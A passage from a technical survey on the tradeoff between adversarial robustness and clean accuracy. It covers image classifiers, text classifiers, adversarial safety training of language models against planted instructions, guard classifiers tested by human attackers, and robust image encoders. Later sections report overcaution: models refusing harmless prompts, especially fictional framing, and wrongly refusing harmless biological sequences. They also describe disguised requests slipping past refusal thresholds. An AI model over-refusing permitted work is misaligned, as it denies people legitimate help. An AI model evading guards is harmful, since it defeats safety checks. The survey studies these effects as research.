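2. Start from pure noise and a chosen label, and let the network remove noise a little at a time until an image appears. Save the image with that label.
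3. Mix the saved images with the real ones and train the classifier robustly on the mixture. Bartoldson and colleagues use seven synthetic images for every real one.

All the information the synthetic images carry about the task comes from the 50,000 originals and the assumptions built into the generator. They help because a network trained adversarially on the originals alone largely memorises them. A generator trained on the same photographs can produce a nearly endless supply of new images, so the classifier seldom sees the same one twice and has to learn patterns that hold across many images. This resembles robust self-training, in which the network learns how images vary from unlabelled inputs.

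Wu and colleagues tested how much the real images still matter. They changed the share of synthetic images in the training of a base-size transformer and measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD:

| Share of synthetic images | Clean | Robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

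Leaving out the real images makes almost no difference. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a wide network only on synthetic images and got 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% under AutoAttack. The first row of the table probably exaggerates the benefit, because transformers overfit small datasets badly and Wu and colleagues didn't stop training early.

Better images can matter more than additional ones. With 100 million images from a 2021 generator, the 28-layer network reached 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy. With 20 million from a better 2023 generator, it reached 92.44% and 67.31%. Synthetic images have also produced better results than the extra real photographs used earlier. RobustBench lists two versions of a 70-layer network from 2021, one trained with extra real photographs (92.23% clean and 66.56% robust) and one with a million synthetic images (88.54% and 64.20%). The 2023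 network with 50 million synthetic images beats both.

Huang and colleagues suspect that realism isn't the main reason for the gains. They cite a finding that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, and in their own measurements a network trained on synthetic images needs slightly fewer dimensions of its representation to classify well (11 instead of 14). Nobody has yet separated the effect of easier images from the effect of more realistic ones.

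### Learning from a diffusion model's features

A diffusion model also builds internal representations of images as it removes noise. Huang and colleagues found them more robust than a standard classifier's and more varied than an adversarially trained classifier's, so they used these representations to guide robust training.

For each training image, they add a little noise to the clean version, pass it through the frozen diffusion model and record the numbers in one of its middle layers. The classifier receives the attacked version. A small extra network, h, converts the classifier's representation into a form comparable with the diffusion model's, and training minimises

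robust training loss − λ · cos( h(classifier's representation), diffusion representation )

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and λ is 1.2. The target comes from the unattacked image, so the attack can move only the classifier's representation, and the classifier learns to move it back toward the target. The diffusion model and h are needed only during training. On CIFAR-10, the method lengthens training by only about 4%.

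| Network | Synthetic images | Clean, without | Clean, with | Robust, without | Robust, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, 34 layers | none | 84.62% | 89.18% | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| Wide, 28 layers | 1 million | 91.12% | 92.32% | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| Wide, 28 layers | 20 million | 92.44% | 93.17% | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| Transformer | 50 million | 94.35% | 95.13% | 71.31% | 72.03% |

The method raises both clean and robust accuracy in every row, so it moves the frontier between them. The gain in clean accuracy is 4.6 points without synthetic images and less than 1 point with 50 million. Huang and colleagues call the two uses of the diffusion model complementary, but the shrinking gains suggest that both uses partly supply the same information.

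Other sources of features didn't work as well. When the target came from a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy was 62.62%, compared with 63.35% without any target. With features from DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, three models trained on large image collections, training collapsed within a few epochs, even at much smaller values of λ. Huang and colleagues conclude that the features are useful here because they come from learning to generate images from noise.

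The diffusion features aren't robust enough to replace adversarial training. In one earlier method, a classifier trained on frozen diffusion features had a reported accuracy of 46.0% under AutoAttack. The method added random noise to each input at test time, and an attack that averaged over the noise reduced its accuracy to 17.3%.

### Scaling laws for robust training

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this progress could continue. They trained hundreds of wide networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted formulas that predict the test loss from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the quality of those images. They measure quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. One diffusion model had an FID of 35.54 when it removed the noise in 5 steps and 1.82 when it took 20. Their main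 formula can be written as

loss = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + FID)ᶜ/Dᵇ + E(1 + FID)ᵈ

The other letters are constants. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and the second is the loss from having too few images. The third remains however large the network and dataset become. They fitted A, B, E, a and b to 40 runs with their best generator, on networks with 6 to 316 million parameters and datasets of 5 to 100 million images. They fitted c and d to runs with three other generators, and the formula then predicted the losses for two more generators that they had held back.

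The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D. A training run takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, and to keep loss as low as possible as computation increases, N and D should grow at almost the same rate. With 100 times the computation, the best network is about 9 times as large and trains on about 11 times as many images. By this rule, the 70-layer network of 2023, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters used the same computation and reached 71.59% robust accuracy instead of 70.69%, with nearly the same clean accuracy.

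With unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts a loss of 0.48, which Bartoldson and colleagues convert to a robust accuracy of about 90%. This is close to their estimate of how well people do on the attacked images, some of which no longer show the original class. Even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times the just over 10²¹ used for their best network. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then current.

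Enlarging these networks does seem a hopeless way to reach human-level robustness, but the exact ceiling is much less certain. It depends on a constant fitted to runs many orders of magnitude smaller, and a second formula that fits the same kind of data gives 0.52 instead of 0.48. The ceiling's agreement with the human estimate could be a coincidence, since the human study was so small.

The constants also describe only one family of networks. The large transformer of Wu and colleagues had fewer parameters than the 94-layer network, a slightly worse generator and a sixth as many different synthetic images, yet it had higher clean and robust accuracy. The transformer also improved with scale. The base-size version had 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy. A network 3.5 times as large reached 94.75% and 72.17%, while tripling the base-size network's training time gave 94.92% and 72.52%.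 The larger network with five times the training reached the 95.76% and 74.97% in the first table.

The scaling laws don't show whether the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks would catch up with that of standard networks. They predict the TRADES loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images in one number, and Bartoldson and colleagues fitted no matching law for standard networks.

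### ImageNet and pretrained networks

The gap has also narrowed on ImageNet, where it started much wider. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. The best standard accuracy rose from 87.54% to 91.00% over the same years, so the gap fell from 25 to about 14 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues started from DINOv3 networks, which had already learned general image features without labels, and trained them robustly on ImageNet at 4/255. They used a transformer and a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, and generated 4 million synthetic images:

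| Robust training | Transformer, clean | Transformer, robust | ConvNeXt, clean | ConvNeXt, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 73.75% | 51.62% | 71.91% | 49.40% |
| With diffusion features | 76.23% | 52.95% | 74.53% | 51.77% |
| With synthetic images | 74.67% | 54.88% | 74.40% | 54.34% |
| With both | 76.86% | 55.53% | 76.30% | 56.42% |

The synthetic images mainly raise robust accuracy. For the transformer, the diffusion features add more to clean accuracy. Pretraining matters about as much as either, since a transformer trained from scratch reached 70.69% clean and 48.06% robust accuracy. Adding diffusion features raised those figures to 73.77% and 50.24%.

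Bunzel matched robust ImageNet models to standard accuracies with a median of 83.12%, about 6 points above the best result in the table. This gap may understate the loss in accuracy, because those standard networks didn't start from DINOv3. A fair comparison needs the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' starting networks after standard fine-tuning, which they don't report.

Scaling up robust training takes a lot of computation because the attack has to run on every batch. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this as an obstacle but cites the CIFAR-10 results with 50 million extra images and the success of larger networks on ImageNet as reasons to try.

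Another way to reduce the resources adversarial training needs is to change only part of a pretrained network. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially trained an ImageNet-pretrained transformer on CIFAR-10 and added up the size of each parameter's gradients. The top 5% of parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total. Their method uses one pass through the training set to find these parameters, then trains them and freezes the rest. It saves memory but not computation, because each step still calculates the full gradient.

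On this transformer, the method was more robust than full adversarial training under all four attacks tested. It also beat LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, by 3.0 points in clean accuracy and 2.8 points in accuracy under 20-step PGD. Freezing most of the weights should help preserve what the network learned in pretraining, including features useful on clean images.

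It is less clear that the selected parameters are specific to robustness, which Wang, Ding and Wang conclude from control experiments. Setting these parameters to zero in a fully trained network reduced accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Even before this change, the network's clean accuracy was about 10 points below that of the best networks trained with synthetic images, so the method has so far reduced the computation needed for robust training without approaching the best results.

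### Larger datasets without robust training

If scale alone produced robustness, standard networks trained on enough images would withstand attacks and there would be no clean accuracy to give up. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks include masks of coloured shapes, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. For each model, they measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled images that an attack makes the model mislabel. Averaged over six kinds of attack, it follows

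attack success rate (%) ≈ 55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

By this formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the attack success rate only from about 36% to 23%. Making the model ten times larger lowers the rate by 13.4 points, while using ten times more data lowers it by 3.2. The two effects are hard to separate because the models trained on more data also tend to be larger. Data curation also seems to matter. The most robust model, a version of DINOv2, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and models trained on roughly 155 times as many images were no more robust.

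These attacks don't use the model's gradients and have no limit on the size of the change, so the results can't be compared with robust accuracy at 8/255. Extra data has not made standard training more robust to gradient attacks within 8/255. The standard networks of Raghunathan and colleagues had less than 1% robust accuracy with or without the extra photographs.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images covered with geometric masks. The networks generalised to masks of new shapes but not to masks in new colours. Six people who classified masked images from ten easy classes stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while most of the models began to fail at the easiest level.

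## The tradeoff in language models

An attacker can shift a pixel by 3%, but to change text they have to swap, add or remove whole words, and a single swap can change what a sentence means. Anyone who trains a text classifier to be robust must therefore first decide which edits count as harmless. Early studies made very different choices and got opposite results for clean accuracy.

### Word swaps and word embeddings

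In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained networks to judge whether IMDB film reviews are positive or negative. Their attacker may replace every word with any of up to eight similar ones, such as "films" with "movies". A typical review then has about 10³¹ allowed versions, too many to search. The training method instead finds the range of values that each word's replacements could feed into the network and passes these ranges through it layer by layer. This gives an upper limit on the loss for any combination of swaps, and training lowers this limit together with the ordinary loss.

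Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, while accuracy under a search-based attack rose from 7.9% to 75.0%. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a simpler network's clean accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, and its accuracy under attack rose from 40.5% to 75.0%.

The robust network labelled only 86% of its own IMDB training reviews correctly, a smaller share than the standard network got right on new reviews, so overfitting doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. Making the robust network larger didn't help. The ranges also include combinations of values that no real word has, so the method may demand more than robustness to word swaps requires. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter limits or better optimisation could recover some accuracy.

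Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) found in *FreeLB* that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy. They perturbed word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, the method raised the average score of the model BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8.

The size of the perturbations probably explains much of the disagreement. In one of their robustness checks, Zhu and colleagues limited the change to 1% of the length of the whole input's embedding. For 25 words with embeddings of equal length, that is 5% of the length of one word's embedding, which is probably too little to turn one word into another. The goals also differed. Zhu and colleagues wanted better clean scores and could choose perturbations that helped, as in AdvProp, whereas Jia and colleagues had to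 defend against a fixed set of swaps.

It is less clear whether the amount of data matters. FreeLB's gain was 3.6 points on a grammar task with 8,500 training examples, but only about 0.4 on two tasks with over 360,000 each. This fits Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training helps most when data are scarce. But robust training lowered accuracy on IMDB, which has only 25,000 labelled training reviews.

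FreeLB is still in use, though methods that need less computation can match it. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a contest on logical reasoning, got the same score with FreeLB as with a simpler penalty, and used the penalty for its larger model to save computation.

### Training language models to resist manipulation

Developers train current language models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions that outsiders plant in documents or web pages. Adversarial training adds manipulated inputs to this training, which can make a model worse at ordinary tasks or make it refuse harmless requests.

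*PIPETTE* (2026) measured how adversarial training affected two small models' performance as agents on ordinary tasks. Each model attempted 97 tasks with no attack present, before and after training on one of two attack datasets. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts.

| Model | Attack dataset | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
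|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 61.9% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 61.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 40.2% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 40.2% | 25.8% | 16.5% |

The loss ranged from one task to 24, and reinforcement learning preserved more ability in every row. Because the loss depends so much on the training method, it can't all be inherent to the task, although the resulting models may also differ in robustness.

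*AdvChain* (2025) reports much smaller losses for two models that reason at length before answering. Adversarial safety training changed their scores on two mathematics tests and a coding test by +0.6 to −2.0 points. The largest drop was on AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems, so 2 points is less than one problem. The trained models also refused fewer harmless prompts than models with conventional safety training.

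Wrong refusals can cluster in particular kinds of request. *CHASE* (2026) tested an adversarially trained model on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The model answered over 60% of prompts in factual categories but refused over 70% of those involving figurative language, games, stories or the privacy of fictional characters. Fictional framing is common in attacks, so the model seems to have learned to treat the framing as a warning sign. Robust image classifiers similarly relied on backgrounds.

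Several methods try to limit these losses. Many perturb a model's embeddings or internal activations, which takes less computation than searching for new attack texts. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) keeps ordinary conversations in the training data to preserve the model's helpfulness. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) adds a penalty on the embeddings and reports better general ability at equal robustness, and better robustness at equal ability. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the attacks a model handles worst, but reports that greater robustness still occasionally led to more wrong refusals.

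### Guard classifiers and the refusal threshold

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and add a separate classifier that blocks harmful exchanges. The classifier scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A guard's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. The last column shows a better guard, which has a mean score of 4 for harmful requests and scores harmless ones as before.

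| Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests refused, better guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 50 | 84 |
| 2 | 2,273 | 84 | 98 |
| 1 | 15,850 | 98 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches 34 more harmful requests and refuses 2,138 more harmless ones. The better guard catches the same 84 harmful requests at a threshold of 3 and wrongly refuses only 135 harmless ones.

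Both effects appear in the guards that Anthropic built for its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a version that put robustness first and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. They then added more kinds of harmless training examples, expanded the data augmentation and reset the thresholds. Refusals fell to about 1.74%, and fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded, though nobody had designed those attacks for the new version.

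A version limited to chemical weapons raised the share of attacks refused from 14% to 95%. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and required 23.7% more computation. Wrong refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions. At a fixed rate of wrong refusals, larger classifiers caught more attacks, as did classifiers trained on more data.

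*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four generations of these guards. Human testers tried to defeat each one. A serious failure was an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five forbidden questions.

| Guard | Traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and reply | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 100% |
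| Reply checked together with request | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 150% |
| Cheap check first, then a full one | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 27.8% |
| First check uses the model's own activations | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

The last guard beats the first on all three measures. Its advantage in robustness over the middle two is uncertain, because the four rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 failures. The refused traffic includes requests that the guard was right to refuse. The 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design is a fairer baseline for their 0.05% than the one they use, the 0.38% from the 2025 study.

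### Is this the tradeoff seen in images?

The threshold example involves no attacker, so it differs from the tradeoff in images, which concerns how much ordinary accuracy a classifier gives up to withstand one. Whenever the scores of harmless and harmful requests overlap, any guard must block some harmless requests or allow some harmful ones, and a developer can change the balance between these errors by moving the threshold, without retraining.

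An attacker who disguises harmful requests can turn the first problem into the second. If a disguise lowers every harmful score by 1, a guard with a threshold of 2 catches only 50 of the 100 harmful requests. To catch 84 again, the developer has to lower the threshold to 1, which raises the number of harmless requests refused from 2,273 to 15,850. The same thing happens with Dobriban and colleagues' classes of unequal size. A guard that used evidence the disguise couldn't change would avoid these extra refusals.

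*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests, and the one with the highest rate still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. But like the 18 ImageNet networks of Su and colleagues, these models differ from one another in many ways at once, so the weak correlation across models doesn't rule out a tradeoff within each one.

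In *BioFirewall* (2026), models were asked to screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of toxins and 38% of harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. If the scores were distributed as in the threshold example, the average scores for toxins and harmless sequences would be about 1.3 standard deviations apart for Sonnet 5 and 2.2 for Opus 4.8, a difference that changing the threshold alone can't produce.

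Lower scores on general tests are harder to classify. An agent may fail an ordinary task because it has lost an ability or because it now mistakes legitimate instructions for attacks. Mathematics problems contain little that a model could mistake for an attack, so the small drops in *AdvChain* are better evidence of lost ability. A clearer test would plot correct refusals against wrong ones at every refusal threshold, on requests without attacks, before and after adversarial training. If training only moved the model along the same curve, it would have traded one kind of error for the other, whereas a worse curve would be closer to the loss seen in image models.

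### Little evidence of brittle features in text

Only indirect evidence suggests that language models' scores depend on brittle features, which are predictive patterns that an allowed change can reverse. The standard IMDB network's accuracy fell to 7.9% under word swaps, which shows that the network is sensitive to word choice. In one review, replacing "found" with "discovered" in the phrase "I've finally found a movie worse than" changed the network's answer from negative to positive. The swap may have reversed a useful pattern, or it may have exposed a flaw in that one network, like the bugs that Nakkiran produced in image classifiers.

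Researchers could adapt the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues to distinguish between these explanations. They would swap words in reviews until a network changed its answer, label each altered review with that wrong answer, and train a new network on the results. If the new network then classified ordinary reviews correctly, the swaps must have carried patterns that predict sentiment. Jia and colleagues didn't run this test.

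Such patterns plausibly exist, because similar words can carry different amounts of evidence. For example, "best" is stronger praise than "better", but the attacker may swap them. Jia and colleagues also considered giving all words linked by allowed swaps the same representation. This would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", because chains of similar words connect them. Ignoring every small difference in wording would therefore remove information that the task needs.

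### Robust image encoders for language models

Many language models that accept images use an encoder such as CLIP, which converts a picture into numbers that the language model can process. Attacks on the picture work as they do against image classifiers. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE, which fine-tunes the encoder φ to keep its output for an attacked image close to the original encoder's output φ₀ for the clean one:

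minimise E[ max over allowed δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

The language model needs no retraining because the outputs for clean images stay similar. LLaVA's average clean score on two captioning and two question-answering tests fell from 76.2 to 71.1 after training at 2/255, and to 65.0 at 4/255. An earlier method that trained on ImageNet labels lowered it to 61.6 and 55.2, respectively.

These methods fine-tune on ImageNet alone, which may erase some of what CLIP learned from a much wider range of pictures. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained an encoder adversarially from the start on web images with captions. Without ImageNet-specific training, it classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.6% for CLIP. Under attack at 4/255, its accuracy was 60.0%, while CLIP's fell to zero. However, the robust encoder was larger and had different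 training data, so the 1.8-point gap may understate how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) also found that adversarial fine-tuning on web images and their captions gave more robustness than using the same kind of loss on ImageNet.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares encoders of equal size inside LLaVA. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions, and the attacks use a budget of 8/255.

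| Encoder | Captions, clean | Questions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 54.5% | 1.1 | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 48.5% | 13.0 | 14.2% |
| Adversarially pretrained on web data | 96.1 | 51.9% | 41.6 | 25.9% |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained adversarially | 92.1 | 49.4% | 43.5 | 30.2% |

Adversarial pretraining reduced clean caption quality about a third as much as FARE did and gave much more robustness. A larger encoder of the same type matched CLIP's clean caption score. The tradeoff returns in the last row, where extra adversarial training raised both attacked scores and lowered both clean ones. The same extra training failed when applied to ordinary CLIP, reducing the clean caption score to 54.8 and leaving no robustness to the strongest attack.
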